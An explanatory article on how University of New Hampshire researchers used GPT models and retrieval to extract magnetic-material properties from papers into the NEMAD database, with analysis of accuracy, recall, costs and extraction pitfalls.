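# How large language models built the NEMAD magnetic materials database

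## What is NEMAD, and why was it built from published papers?

The Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD) is a public collection of data on magnetic materials. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire built it by using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to extract the measurements reported in scientific papers. Each entry gives a chemical composition and the properties that one article reports for it, such as the temperature at which the material loses its magnetism. The database has two versions so far, one from 2024 with 26,706 entries and one from 2025 with 67,573.

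Jiadong Zang, a physics professor at the university, conceived the project. Suman Itani, his doctoral student, and Yibo Zhang, a postdoctoral researcher in physics and chemistry, built the database. *Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD)*, the preprint that describes the 2024 version (Itani, Zhang and Zang, 2024), also credits Itani with the machine-learning models that the team trained on the data, and Zhang with the website. The US Department of Energy's Office of Basic Energy Sciences funded the work under award DE-SC0020221.

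The team's practical motive is to find substitutes for the rare-earth elements in the strongest permanent magnets. The university's announcement, *UNH Researchers Harness AI to Discover Magnetic Materials* (Potier, 2025), describes these elements as expensive, imported and increasingly hard to obtain. The team's work on the 2025 version produced 25 candidate compounds.

The preprint came out in September 2024, and the team revised it in September 2025. *Nature Communications* published the paper on 24 October 2025, and the university announced it on 3 November. The Concord Monitor (2025) reran the announcement two days later, and the trade magazine of ASM International (2026) carried a short item in January. *Breakthrough AI Tool Identifies 25 Previously Unknown Magnetic Materials* (Potier, 2026), a reworked copy of the announcement, appeared on the website SciTechDaily in February. All of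 this coverage is based on the university's announcement, so it doesn't independently confirm it. The announcement counts 67,573 "entries", but the newspaper and SciTechDaily call them "materials". "Entries" is the safer word, because two articles on the same compound can produce two rows.

### What makes a magnet, and what there is to measure

Magnetic materials contain magnetic moments. *Ferromagnetic Materials*, a University of Cambridge teaching package from DoITPoMS, compares these moments to microscopic bar magnets. In a ferromagnet, such as iron, cobalt or nickel, the moments line up in parallel and can stay that way after an external field is removed. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring moments point in opposite directions. In the simplest case they cancel, so the material has no overall magnetization even though its moments are ordered. In a ferrimagnet, the opposing moments differ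 in size, so they cancel only partly.

Heat destroys all of these arrangements. A ferromagnet loses its spontaneous magnetism above its Curie temperature, where thermal energy overcomes the forces that keep the moments aligned. The equivalent limit for an antiferromagnet is its Néel temperature. Both temperatures vary widely between compounds. Alaei, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum benchmarks for magnetic energies and transition temperatures*, list a measured Curie temperature of 69 kelvin (K) for europium oxide, about −204 °C, and measured Néel temperatures of 67 K for manganese fluoride and 523 K for nickel oxide. Europium oxide is unsuitable for motors because it loses its ferromagnetism far below room temperature, which is about 293 K.

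A magnet's performance also depends on its coercivity and crystal structure. Coercivity is the reverse magnetic field needed to bring a magnet's magnetization to zero, and a permanent magnet needs it to be high. Crystal structure is the repeating arrangement of the atoms, described by its smallest repeating block (the unit cell) and its symmetry (the space group). It affects magnetism because most crystals have "easy" directions, along which the magnetic moments tend to point, and "hard" directions, which require a stronger field to magnetize the material.

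The neodymium magnet, Nd<sub>2</sub>Fe<sub>14</sub>B, shows how a material's composition and structure affect its magnetic properties. The International Union of Crystallography (IUCr, 2025) calls it the basis of the strongest known permanent magnet. It dates from 1982, and manufacturers use it in electric-car motors, wind turbines and hard disks. *An introduction of Nd2Fe14B* (Wang, 2021) gives a Curie temperature of 310–400 °C (roughly 580–670 K) and a coercivity of 750–2,000 kiloamperes per metre. The unit cell is tetragonal, a box with a square base 8.80 ångströms on a side and a height of 12.19 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). All the neodymium and iron moments lie parallel to the box's long axis. The iron supplies large moments, and the neodymium supplies most of the preference for a single axis, which makes the magnetization hard to reverse.

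Neodymium magnets also corrode and perform poorly at high temperatures, and manufacturers often add dysprosium, another rare earth, to compensate. Samarium-cobalt magnets (SmCo<sub>5</sub>) have a much higher Curie temperature of 720 °C, but their energy product, a standard measure of a magnet's strength, is lower. According to Wang's figures, it is 120–200 kilojoules per cubic metre, compared with 200–440 for neodymium magnets. Anyone looking for a replacement therefore needs data on several properties of each compound, not just its Curie temperature.

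### Language models, tokens and prompts

A large language model is a neural network that its developers train on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. It handles text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words; a long chemical formula may break into several. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, and companies usually charge by the token. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, typically an instruction and the material to work on. For the 2024 version, Itani and colleagues wrote prompts that asked for details such as the exact composition of the magnetic materials in an article. They included one example of the output format they wanted, a technique called one-shot prompting. The team wrote these prompts for OpenAI's existing GPT models, so SciTechDaily's statement that the researchers trained an AI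 system to read papers is misleading, at least for the 2024 version. Using existing models is a large part of the method's appeal, since collecting a different property mostly means rewriting a prompt.

### Why not calculate the properties instead?

A more direct alternative to mining old papers is to compute a material's properties from scratch. The standard method is density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a material's energy from the density of its electrons. Large public databases such as the Materials Project are built on DFT calculations. The theory is exact in principle, but one ingredient, which accounts for the subtler ways electrons affect each other, has no known exact formula, so physicists choose among approximations.

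Itani and colleagues argue that such calculations work less well for magnetism than for other properties. They say the standard approximations poorly describe materials whose electrons interact strongly, especially itinerant magnets, where the electrons responsible for the magnetism move through the metal. Calculating a Curie temperature also takes a second step, in which the physicist extracts the strength of the interactions between moments and puts it into a simplified model. The team considers the results good for only a short list of materials. They add that the calculation requires knowing the crystal structure in advance, and that the amount of computation grows steeply with the size of the unit cell, which has 68 atoms in the neodymium magnet.

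Later work supports much of this. Alaei and colleagues took five insulating antiferromagnets and calculated the energy difference between the parallel and opposed arrangements of their magnetic moments, which largely reflects how stable the magnetic order is. They then compared the results with reference values derived from neutron-scattering experiments. For the iron oxide Fe<sub>2</sub>O<sub>3</sub>, the reference was 239.5 millielectronvolts per magnetic atom, while four versions of DFT gave 171.2, 338.8, 392.9 and 506.9. The highest is about three times the lowest. The methods' average errors across the five compounds ranged from 34.7 to 112.3 millielectronvolts, and no method was the most accurate for every compound. Because these compounds are insulators, the test doesn't directly measure how well DFT handles the itinerant magnets that most worry the New Hampshire team, but it does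 show that results depend heavily on the choice of approximation.

The second step also adds errors. For nickel oxide, Alaei and colleagues used interaction strengths fitted to neutron data instead of calculated with DFT, in a model simplified enough for a full quantum simulation. The simulation gave a Néel temperature of 595 K, compared with the measured 523 K.

DFT does better on the less demanding question of which magnetic arrangement a material adopts. In one setting of the calculations in *Catalogue of Collinear Magnetic Structures in Stoichiometric Materials* (2026), 91 of the 117 materials that settled into a magnetic state matched the experimental structure. *Magnetic Structures Database from Symmetry-aided High-Throughput Calculations* (2026) reports a match for 340 compounds, or 83%. Its estimate of overall reliability for highly symmetric crystals is lower, about 75%, because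 the procedure must first generate the right arrangement as a candidate. The team's complaint therefore seems fair for transition temperatures but somewhat too broad for the type of order. Even so, a method that is wrong for one material in four or five would mislabel thousands of materials in a collection of tens of thousands. Databases of calculated properties also sometimes disagree with each other. Sun and Peng (2026), in *MagTrace*, cite a pairwise comparison of three large databases, in which two databases disagreed about whether a compound was magnetic for up to 15% of the compounds they shared.

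I would expect calculation to help least with coercivity if the only options were simulating a perfect crystal and measuring a real sample.

This is because, according to DoITPoMS, imperfections in the crystal pin the boundaries between magnetic regions, and the reverse field has to drag the boundaries past them. Coercivity therefore depends on how the sample was made as well as on its formula, so it has to be measured. Wang gives a theoretical value of 7.65 tesla for the neodymium magnet, but real ones reach the equivalent of about 0.9–2.5 tesla, and their coercivity changes with the size of the grains in the metal.

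The team also wanted data for machine learning. A model trained on calculated labels also learns the calculation's errors, and according to Itani and colleagues, almost all earlier models that classified materials by magnetic type were trained on DFT data. Models that predicted transition temperatures had very few training examples at the high temperatures where useful magnets operate.

### Scattered measurements and the limits of hand curation

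Physicists have measured magnetic materials for more than a century, but the results are scattered across journal articles and reference works such as Buschow's *Handbook of Magnetic Materials*, where software cannot easily extract them. Earlier automated databases had gathered transition temperatures and little else. The main collection that experts compile by hand is the Bilbao Crystallographic Server's *MAGNDATA*, which holds published magnetic structures. Each record has enough information to determine the position and magnetic moment of every atom, and users can download it as a standard file.

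That level of detail takes time. Gallego, Perez-Mato and colleagues (2014) announced the collection, with more than 140 entries, in *A collection of magnetic structures with cif-like files as a database seed*. Perez-Mato's lecture slides, *MAGNDATA* (2023), reported more than 2,000 entries by January 2023 and named four people who maintained it. According to Sun and Peng, it had 2,447 by October 2026. MAGNDATA has therefore grown by fewer than 120 entries a year recently. At that rate, it would need more than five centuries to reach the 67,573 entries in NEMAD's 2025 version.

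The comparison makes NEMAD look better than it should, because its entries contain less detail about magnetic structure than MAGNDATA's. Sun and Peng note that NEMAD records at most the kind of order a material has, such as ferromagnetic or antiferromagnetic, and leaves out how the pattern of moments repeats through the crystal. Anyone who needs the direction of each moment still has to consult MAGNDATA or the original paper. But Sun and Peng also estimate that determining one material's magnetic order from the literature can take a person hours to days, which rules out manual work for the thousands of examples that machine learning needs.

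Itani and colleagues had made much the same case in 2024, when they put MAGNDATA at around 2,000 materials. They objected that it was small, covered few properties and suited people looking up one material at a time. The last objection is weaker now because the server's page explains how to download the whole database. The other two still apply, and automated extraction could address them.

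## How did the team's first extraction system work?

Before NEMAD, the New Hampshire team built GPTArticleExtractor, a workflow that uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to turn a scientific article into a structured record. In *GPTArticleExtractor*, Zhang, Itani and colleagues (2024) tested it on 22,120 articles from the *Journal of Magnetism and Magnetic Materials*, published from 2000 to 2023. They downloaded the articles through the publisher Elsevier's text-mining service. They wanted to extract each material's chemical formula, crystal structure, and Curie, Néel or other transition temperature. The team later developed this workflow into NEMAD's pipeline, and many of their changes addressed its failures.

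### From article to record

The system first screens articles with GPT-3.5, which receives only the title and abstract and is instructed to return "True" if the article is a research study about materials and "False" if it isn't. A program then splits each article that passes the screening into 500-token segments. *LitMOF* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) puts a typical chemistry paper at about 10,000 tokens, which would make 20 segments.

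The team wrote separate prompts about the article's temperatures, compounds, crystal structure and space group. For each prompt, the workflow searched for the five segments closest to it in content, and GPT-3.5 wrote a short answer from them. GPT-4 then received the title, the abstract and GPT-3.5's answers, and combined them into a record in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read. In the final prompt, the team instructed GPT-4 to treat the title and abstract as primary sources and the answers as secondary ones. Using a search to select the text that a language model works from is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

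Cost was one reason for using two models. At the time, GPT-3.5 cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens and GPT-4 cost $0.06, thirty times as much. Sending a whole 10,000-token article to GPT-4 would have cost about 60 cents, while GPT-3.5 could process four sets of five segments for about 2 cents. The search also kept each prompt short, which mattered because, according to Itani and colleagues, the models were less effective with all the sections of a paper as input. It didn't necessarily reduce the total amount of text, since four sets also come to 10,000 tokens.

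However, GPT-4 never receives the segments, so if GPT-3.5 misses a temperature, GPT-4 can recover it only from the title or abstract.

### How vector search picks the segments

To compare a question with a segment, the workflow uses a neural network to convert both into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The network has been trained to give texts with related meanings vectors that lie close together. One OpenAI model's vectors have 1,536 numbers by default, according to the company's developer guide *Vector embeddings*. Zhang and colleagues don't name the model they used for this step.

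They do name Euclidean distance as a way of measuring closeness. This is ordinary straight-line distance. For a question with the vector (q₁, q₂) and a segment with the vector (x₁, x₂), it is

d = √[(q₁ − x₁)² + (q₂ − x₂)²]

and longer vectors simply add more squared differences under the root. Suppose the question "What is the Curie temperature?" has the vector (0.9, 0.2), and an article has three segments. The numbers here are invented, and real vectors are far longer.

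| Segment | Vector | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction, discussing the Curie temperatures of related compounds | (0.9, 0.3) | √(0.0² + 0.1²) | 0.10 |
| Results, giving the new compound's Curie temperature | (0.7, 0.4) | √(0.2² + 0.2²) | 0.28 |
| Methods, describing the furnace | (0.2, 0.8) | √(0.7² + 0.6²) | 0.92 |

The search correctly ranks the segment about the furnace last. But if it returned only the closest segment, the model would receive the introduction and not the measured value. Returning five segments makes this less likely but still possible, because distance measures whether a segment is about the same subject as the question, and a segment on the right subject may not contain the answer.

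FAISS (Facebook AI Similarity Search), an open-source library from Meta, ranks the segments. Douze, Johnson and colleagues explain in *The Faiss library* (2024) that FAISS only searches vectors and that a separate program has to create them. In its simplest mode, FAISS calculates the distance from the question to every stored vector and returns the *k* nearest, where *k* is five in the team's workflow. It also offers faster, approximate methods for very large collections, but an article with 20 or so segments hardly needs them. When the workflow misses a value, the more likely causes are how the program cut the text and how the vectors represent it.

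### What the 83.2% measures

The workflow identified 4,639 of the 22,120 articles as reporting magnetic materials. The team then checked the resulting records against the original articles by hand and sorted them into five groups. The record counts below are calculated from the percentages that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Result of the manual check | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
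| Complete structure and transition temperature | 44.5% | 2,064 |
| Transition temperature only | 20.4% | 946 |
| Structure only | 15.5% | 719 |
| From a purely theoretical paper | 2.8% | 130 |
| Completely irrelevant | 16.8% | 779 |

The paper gives an overall figure of 83.2%, which it calls a "yield rate" in one place and an "accuracy rate" in another. This is the sum of the first four rows, which cover everything that wasn't completely irrelevant. It therefore includes records with no transition temperature, and even the theoretical results that the team had to discard because the database was only for experimental data.

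So the 83.2% is closer to the precision of the article selection than to the precision of the extracted data. About five in six of the selected articles had some bearing on the subject, but a record with a wrong Curie temperature or space group could still count towards the 83.2% as long as the article was relevant. The paper doesn't report how many values the reviewers found to be wrong.

A stricter measure is the share of selected articles that led to a usable entry. The finished database had 2,035 entries, or 44% of the 4,639 selected articles. The entry count is slightly below the number of complete records, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also doesn't distinguish between records that were incomplete because the article may not have reported a property and those where the workflow may have failed to extract it.

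The finished database is probably more accurate than any of these percentages suggest, since the team checked every entry against its source. The abstract describes the database as "automatically generated", which is true of the first draft, but people also took part in the selection that followed.

The manual review also removed many articles published before about 2012. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands recent articles better. That is possible, but older articles may also have been less likely to report both a structure and a transition temperature, and the published figures aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

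### How many articles did it miss?

To estimate how many qualifying articles the workflow had missed, the team checked a random sample of 100 articles that the workflow had not identified and found that 13 met the criteria for inclusion. The team concluded that about 2,000 more articles in the collection might qualify.

The arithmetic supports that estimate. The workflow left 17,481 articles unidentified, and 13% of those is about 2,270. If those 2,270 met the same standard as the finished entries and each would have added one entry, the database had captured 2,035 of roughly 4,300 eligible articles, a recall of about 47%. With a sample of only 100, sampling error would allow a recall from about 36% to 60%. Itani and colleagues later credited GPTArticleExtractor with high precision and recall, but this test did not support the claim of high recall.

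Low recall is mostly an inconvenience for someone who wants a list of known magnets, but it matters more for machine learning if the missing articles differ systematically from those the workflow found. They may well differ here, since the team traced the failures to data presented in tables, images and long, complex sentences.

### Why selecting segments loses data

Limiting segments to 500 tokens can cut a sentence in two. If a compound's name falls at the end of one segment and its Curie temperature at the start of the next, the search may return only one of the segments. Zhang and colleagues say this is a likely reason for the missed articles.

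The system has more trouble with articles about several materials. The search returns five segments whether an article covers one compound or a dozen, and Itani and colleagues report that the system sometimes missed materials and properties when an article had multiple entries. Other parts of the design probably made this worse. GPT-3.5 answers the questions about compounds and temperatures separately, so GPT-4 has to work out from two summaries which temperature belongs to which compound. GPT-4's prompt also asks for "the material being studied", in the singular.

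The workflow also had trouble with compositions that contain a variable. Physicists often study a family of compounds in which one element gradually replaces another, and write the family as a single formula, such as La<sub>1−x</sub>Sr<sub>x</sub>MnO<sub>3</sub>. An article might give this formula in the introduction, list the values x = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the methods section, and report three Curie temperatures in the results. The model needs all three passages to match each temperature to its composition.

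Many transition temperatures appear only in tables or images, which GPTArticleExtractor could not interpret. Converting a table to plain text only partly solves the problem, because a segment boundary can still separate the numbers from their column headings. Without its heading, "312" might be a Curie temperature, a Néel temperature or something else.

Later research on other kinds of data suggests these are general weaknesses of the approach. *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable* (2026) tested how well two models that turn text into vectors could find the right part of a table. When each row was a separate item and the table was written in the format that generally worked best, one model ranked the right row among its top five results for 93% of queries, and the other did so for 90%. With blocks of ten lines, the figures fell to 74% and 83%. Larger blocks contain more unrelated material,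 which can make the relevant row harder to find.

That result also casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' proposal to use longer segments. Longer segments would split fewer sentences, but in the table study, going from ten lines to twenty brought no consistent improvement. The team's other suggestions addressed the causes more directly. They proposed adding examples of different writing styles to the prompts, and using text recognition or image-capable models for tables and figures.

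Kim and colleagues made a more direct comparison while building a database of metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal atoms linked by organic molecules. They ran the same model with the same prompts on one article, first with the full text and then with only six of its 43 segments, selected by a search. Each segment had 512 tokens and overlapped with its neighbours, a design close to the New Hampshire team's. For the first of the article's two materials, the model filled 11 of 12 fields from the full text but only four from the selected segments. The missing fields included the chemical formula, the space group and the dimensions of the unit cell.

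One article can't establish an error rate, and the test may be harsher than GPTArticleExtractor's normal conditions because Kim and colleagues' main prompt asks for all the fields at once, while the New Hampshire workflow ran separate searches for different properties. Still, the missing fields include the kind of structural detail that Zhang and colleagues were trying to collect. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to papers spreading information about one material across the main text, tables and captions. Authors also define a label such as "compound 1" once and then use it throughout, so a segment that contains only the label doesn't identify the material.

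Giving the model more of the article doesn't solve every problem with tables. In *Publishing FAIR and Machine-actionable Reviews in Materials Science*, D'Souza, Auer and colleagues (2026) asked language models precise questions about tables in review articles. Models working from the PDFs often had trouble with the tables' structure and with numerical accuracy. Their answers were much more reliable when they received the same tables as structured data.

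The review *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) still lists searching for relevant segments among the ways to improve extraction, and Kim and colleagues recommend it for searches across many documents. There is less reason to use it when a single article fits easily within a model's input limit, as a 10,000-token paper does in models that accept 100,000 tokens or more. The New Hampshire team dropped segment selection for the 2024 version of NEMAD and gave GPT-4o nearly the whole article.

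## How does the NEMAD pipeline turn an article into entries?

For the 2024 version of NEMAD, the team gathered about 40,000 article identifiers with a keyword search, downloaded the articles and converted them to plain text. The team then gave GPT-4o most of each article, and it returned one record for each chemical composition. The team kept only the records with a transition temperature, which left 26,706 entries.

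### Finding and downloading the articles

A web-scraping program searched journal websites using the terms "Ferromagnetic", "Anti-ferromagnetic", "Curie" and "Néel", and collected the Digital Object Identifiers (DOIs) of the matching articles. A DOI is a permanent code for one publication, and each NEMAD entry includes the DOI of its source. Itani and colleagues reported 40,000 DOIs in their preprint, but more than 50,000 on a later poster about the same 26,706 entries. They don't explain the difference. The larger number may include duplicates or articles that failed to download.

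A search for "Curie" can return articles about ferroelectric materials, which lose their permanent electric polarization at a temperature also called the Curie temperature. Many of these materials aren't magnetic. GPTArticleExtractor screened out unsuitable articles before extraction. The preprint doesn't mention a screening step for NEMAD, so the extraction prompt, which is about magnetic materials, may have been the only filter for such articles.

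The team downloaded the articles through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request data directly from a publisher's servers. Itani, Zhang and Zang (2025) describe the same method more fully in *Large Language Model-Driven Database for Thermoelectric Materials*, their paper on a sister project covering materials that convert heat into electricity. They collected about 20,000 DOIs from Elsevier journals and requested the full texts with a key issued by Elsevier.

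NEMAD's 2024 version also relied on Elsevier, which affected the materials it covers. About 35% of the entries are antiferromagnets, and Itani and colleagues suggest two reasons why the share isn't higher. Iron-rich alloys, which tend to be ferromagnetic, come in an almost unlimited number of compositions. Many antiferromagnets are oxides, and the physicists who study them often publish elsewhere. The 35% share therefore reflects where physicists publish as well as how common antiferromagnets are, and the team proposed adding other publishers, such as the American Physical Society.

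### Turning an article into plain text

Most of the articles came as XML, a format that puts nested labels around each part of a document. A program can use these labels to tell a paragraph from a table cell, which is much harder in a PDF because a PDF mainly records where to print each character. The team wrote a script that extracted the text and tables and saved them as plain text in a CSV file, a simple kind of spreadsheet, with columns for each article's DOI, title, abstract and body.

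This gave the language model access to the tables that GPTArticleExtractor could not interpret. Plain text can still lose some of a table's meaning. Suppose the heading "Coercivity" spans two columns, one for measurements at 10 K and one for 300 K. If the script writes "Coercivity" above the first column only, the second is labeled with just a temperature, and a model could assign its numbers to some other property.

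The preprint describes only text and tables as input, although GPT-4o can also interpret images. Physicists often find a Curie temperature by plotting magnetization against temperature, and if they don't state the result in the text or a table, the pipeline can't recover it.

### Why the whole article replaced selected segments

The earlier workflow's FAISS search for segments worked poorly when an article covered several compounds or used formulas with a variable. In both cases, the model needed information from several parts of the article at once.

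When GPT-4o became available, the team gave it everything in each article except the introduction and references. They say the results were more comprehensive, precise and organized than before, but give no figures from a side-by-side test. The best numerical support is Kim and colleagues' test on a single chemistry article, in which a model filled far more fields from the full text than from selected segments.

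The team doesn't explain why it left out the introduction and references. A sensible reason to remove the introduction is that authors use it to discuss other people's measurements. If the model recorded those as new results, one Curie temperature could enter the database several times, once from the original article and again from each article that cites it. The references contain many compound names but hardly any data.

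Removing the introduction can also remove the definitions of abbreviations, which authors often put there. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* gives nearly the same example, in which an extraction system has to link an abbreviation in a table to its definition in the introduction. Without the introduction, GPT-4o would have to find the definition in the abstract or methods section, or guess it. It may well recognise "LSMO" as a lanthanum strontium manganese oxide, but the abbreviation alone doesn't give the proportions of lanthanum and strontium.

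### What whole-article input costs

The old workflow already sent GPT-3.5 about as many tokens as a typical article contains, so giving a model the whole article did not add many. The main difference was that a much stronger model now processed all the tokens.

GPT-4o's price made this affordable. OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens when it launched the model in May 2024 and $2.50 from that August. At the time of the earlier workflow, the standard GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. The estimates below assume a 10,000-token article and, for the old workflow, a final GPT-4 prompt of 1,000 tokens. They cover only input and exclude the cost of screening.

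| Method | Input per article | Cost per article | Cost for 40,000 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments to GPT-3.5, then its answers to GPT-4 | 11,000 tokens | 5 cents | $2,000 |
| Whole article to GPT-4 | 10,000 tokens | 30 cents | $12,000 |
| Whole article to GPT-4o | 10,000 tokens | 2.5–5 cents | $1,000–2,000 |

On these assumptions, giving GPT-4o the whole article cost about the same as the old workflow at first, and about half as much after the price cut in August. Leaving out the introduction and references would lower the cost further. Output costs more per token than input, but three short records would add less than a cent.

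The estimate for GPT-4o also assumes one request per article. The team wanted 13 pieces of information about each material, and requesting them separately would have meant sending the article 13 times, which would have cost roughly 33 to 65 cents. The output format suggests that a single request was enough, because it puts all the properties of a composition in one record, but the team doesn't say so.

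### What the prompts ask for

Before writing the prompts, the team read articles from a range of publications to learn how authors describe each property. The preprint quotes the prompt for chemical composition, which begins "Provide an exact chemical composition of the magnetic materials studied in the article". The prompt then states that some formulas have variable proportions and instructs the model to "include any value of the variable mentioned".

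Both parts of the prompt address weaknesses of the earlier system. The prompt asks about "materials" in the plural, where GPTArticleExtractor's final prompt used the singular. The instruction about variables tells the model to replace a general formula with the specific compositions that the authors made. A general formula is of little use in a database because each composition has its own Curie temperature.

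Another way to handle general formulas is to discard them. *Machine-accelerated extraction of experimental superconducting parameters for physical insight and prediction* (2026) describes a cleaning program that rejects any formula with an unresolved variable, such as FeSe<sub>1−x</sub>S<sub>x</sub>. This is safer, but it loses the measurement whenever the language model fails to fill in the variable. The two approaches would work well together, with a prompt to request specific compositions and a program to reject any general formulas that remain. The NEMAD preprint describes only the prompt.

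The team's one-shot prompt included an example of the output format. Software can combine thousands of answers only if they all use the same field names, and without the example, the model might write "Curie temperature" for one article and "T<sub>C</sub>" for the next. GPT-4o returned a list of dictionaries, which are sets of labelled values, with one dictionary for each composition.

Itani and colleagues describe the composition prompt and the one-shot format before they introduce GPT-4o, and their overview diagram still includes the FAISS search. They present the larger input as the main change, so they probably kept the prompts mostly the same, though they don't say so outright.

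### A worked example

The following passage, table and measurements are invented. Suppose an article contains this text:

> Samples A, B and C of La<sub>1−x</sub>Sr<sub>x</sub>MnO<sub>3</sub> have x = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Sample A is orthorhombic (space group Pnma), while B and C are rhombohedral (R-3c). The table lists their Curie temperatures and their coercivities at 10 K.

| Sample | Curie temperature (K) | Coercivity (Oe) |
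|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 60 |
| B | 310 | 40 |
| C | 370 | 25 |

"Oe" stands for oersted, a unit of magnetic field. A correct answer from the model would contain three records, shown here with simplified field names:

```
[
  {"composition": "La0.9Sr0.1MnO3", "curie_K": 150,
   "crystal_structure": "orthorhombic",
   "space_group": "Pnma", "coercivity_Oe": 60},

  {"composition": "La0.8Sr0.2MnO3", "curie_K": 310,
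   "crystal_structure": "rhombohedral",
   "space_group": "R-3c", "coercivity_Oe": 40},

  {"composition": "La0.7Sr0.3MnO3", "curie_K": 370,
   "crystal_structure": "rhombohedral",
   "space_group": "R-3c", "coercivity_Oe": 25}
]
```

None of these three formulas appears in the article. To write the first one, the model has to match sample A to x = 0.1, calculate the proportion of lanthanum as 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and put both numbers into the general formula. It then has to take the temperature and coercivity from row A of the table and the crystal structure from the text. For samples B and C, it has to copy one statement about structure into two records. The DOI is easier because it is already in the CSV file, and a program can add it to each record without using the model.

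### How a value can end up with the wrong composition

All the measurements in the example depend on the sentence that links the sample letters to the values of x. If that sentence were in the introduction, GPT-4o wouldn't receive it. The model might still find the three values of x elsewhere and pair them with the rows in order. This would work for the table above, but if the table listed sample C first, the model would give La<sub>0.9</sub>Sr<sub>0.1</sub>MnO<sub>3</sub> a Curie temperature of 370 K instead of 150 K. An automatic check would be unlikely to catch the error, because the record would have a valid formula, a believable temperature and the correct format.

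Authors may also summarise a trend instead of listing every value. Suppose the article had no table and stated only that the Curie temperature rises from 150 K at x = 0.1 to 370 K at x = 0.3. The prompt requires the model to include every value of x, so it should produce a record for x = 0.2 but leave the temperature field empty, because the article doesn't give that value. If the model used the midpoint instead, it would write 260 K, which is 50 K below the measured value in the example.

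Values cited from other articles are another risk, because they also appear outside introductions. A results table might include a row for La<sub>0.7</sub>Ca<sub>0.3</sub>MnO<sub>3</sub> with a Curie temperature of 250 K and a reference number. GPT-4o could turn that row into a fourth record. The formula and temperature would be right, but the entry would have the DOI of an article whose authors never made the material.

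Another problem arises when an article describes two samples with the same composition. For example, it might report a coercivity of 90 Oe for a piece of La<sub>0.7</sub>Sr<sub>0.3</sub>MnO<sub>3</sub> heated to 900 °C and 25 Oe for another heated to 1,200 °C. The 2024 format has one record per composition and no separate field for heat treatment, so the model has to choose one value, put both in one field or create two records that look contradictory. Either value alone would be correct for the formula but would hide the reason for the difference. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* lists linking a value to how a particular sample was processed and tested among the less developed parts of extraction systems.

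Units can also cause errors. A Curie temperature of 97 °C has to become 370 K, and a coercivity of 0.5 kilo-oersted has to become 500 Oe. For the thermoelectric database, Itani and colleagues wrote a separate script to convert all values to standard units. NEMAD's fields have fixed units too, so either the model or a later program must have converted the values, but the NEMAD preprint doesn't specify which.

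### Which records the team kept

Some records were incomplete, so the team required every composition in the 2024 version to have at least one transition temperature. If the invented article had a sample D with x = 0.4 and reported only its coercivity, the team would have dropped that record.

The preprint lists the Curie–Weiss temperature as a transition temperature alongside the Curie and Néel temperatures, although strictly speaking it isn't one. Physicists obtain it by fitting a formula to a material's magnetic response at high temperatures, and it can differ greatly from the temperature at which the magnetic order disappears. The distinction probably made little difference to the rule. About 65% of the entries are ferromagnets, 33% have only a Néel temperature and 3% have both a Curie and a Néel temperature. These rounded shares cover essentially the whole database, so few entries can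 have only a Curie–Weiss temperature.

The rule was looser than the standard for the team's earlier database, which was meant to include crystal structures as well as transition temperatures, so the two systems' yields are hard to compare directly. NEMAD's 2024 version has 26,706 entries from about 40,000 DOIs, or 0.67 per article. For the earlier database, Zhang and colleagues obtained 2,035 entries from 22,120 articles, or 0.09 per article. Counting all its records with a transition temperature, with or without a structure, would raise that yield to about 0.14.

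NEMAD still has nearly five times as many entries per article, or about four times if the poster's figure of 50,000 DOIs is right. Better extraction from articles with several materials could explain much of the increase. But a keyword search also yields a higher proportion of relevant articles than collecting everything from one journal, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of GPT-4o.

The rule checks only that a temperature is present, so it has no effect on accuracy. It would accept a record that pairs sample C's temperature with sample A's formula, and it would reject a correct record for sample D because that record has no temperature.

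### What changed in the 2025 version

The 2025 version has 67,573 entries, about two and a half times the 26,706 in the 2024 version. Descriptions of its method by the university and later users of the data are much less detailed than the 2024 preprint and don't show how much of the earlier pipeline the team kept.

Mahata and Priefer (2026) give the most informative of these descriptions in *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys*, where they used NEMAD to search for alloys that are easy to magnetize and demagnetize. They write that the database draws on "historical sources" as well as scientific articles, and that it accepts a composition with at least one magnetic property or transition temperature. They don't specify which version they are describing, but this rule contradicts the 2024 preprint, so they probably mean the 2025 version. Their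 account is second-hand, since they took their records from the public database and didn't repeat the original extraction.

If they are right, sample D would now qualify on its coercivity alone. Many real articles probably contain similar data. For example, an engineer trying to improve a neodymium magnet may measure the coercivity of dozens of samples without measuring the Curie temperature again, because it is already well known. The 2024 rule excluded all of those results, which could amount to many entries.

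The looser rule may therefore explain part of the growth, but how much is unclear. The historical sources would also have added entries, and the team may have included more publishers, as it had said it wanted to. Changes to the models or prompts could have recovered more data from the same articles. Counting the entries in the 2025 version that have no transition temperature would be one way to measure the rule's effect, since the 2024 rule would have excluded them all.

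The team probably continued to extract data from article text. In *A New Workflow for Materials Discovery*, Schoener, Hu and colleagues (2026) write that NEMAD's method passes the text of articles to language models, which return material properties in a structured format. For predictions with the original NEMAD data, they list average errors of 56 K for Curie temperatures and 38 K for Néel temperatures. The abstract of the 2024 preprint gives 62 K and 32 K, which suggests that Schoener and colleagues used the 2025 version. They describe the method in only one sentence and don't say whether the models still received articles without their introductions, or whether the prompts still contained one example.

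### What did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each do?

GPT-4o extracted the data for the 2024 version. The team couldn't have used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, because Google first released it in December 2024, three months after the preprint. The team used both models for the 2025 version, but it isn't clear how it divided the work between them. Potier doesn't name either model in the university's announcement, nor do Schoener and colleagues or Mahata and Priefer in their descriptions of the database.

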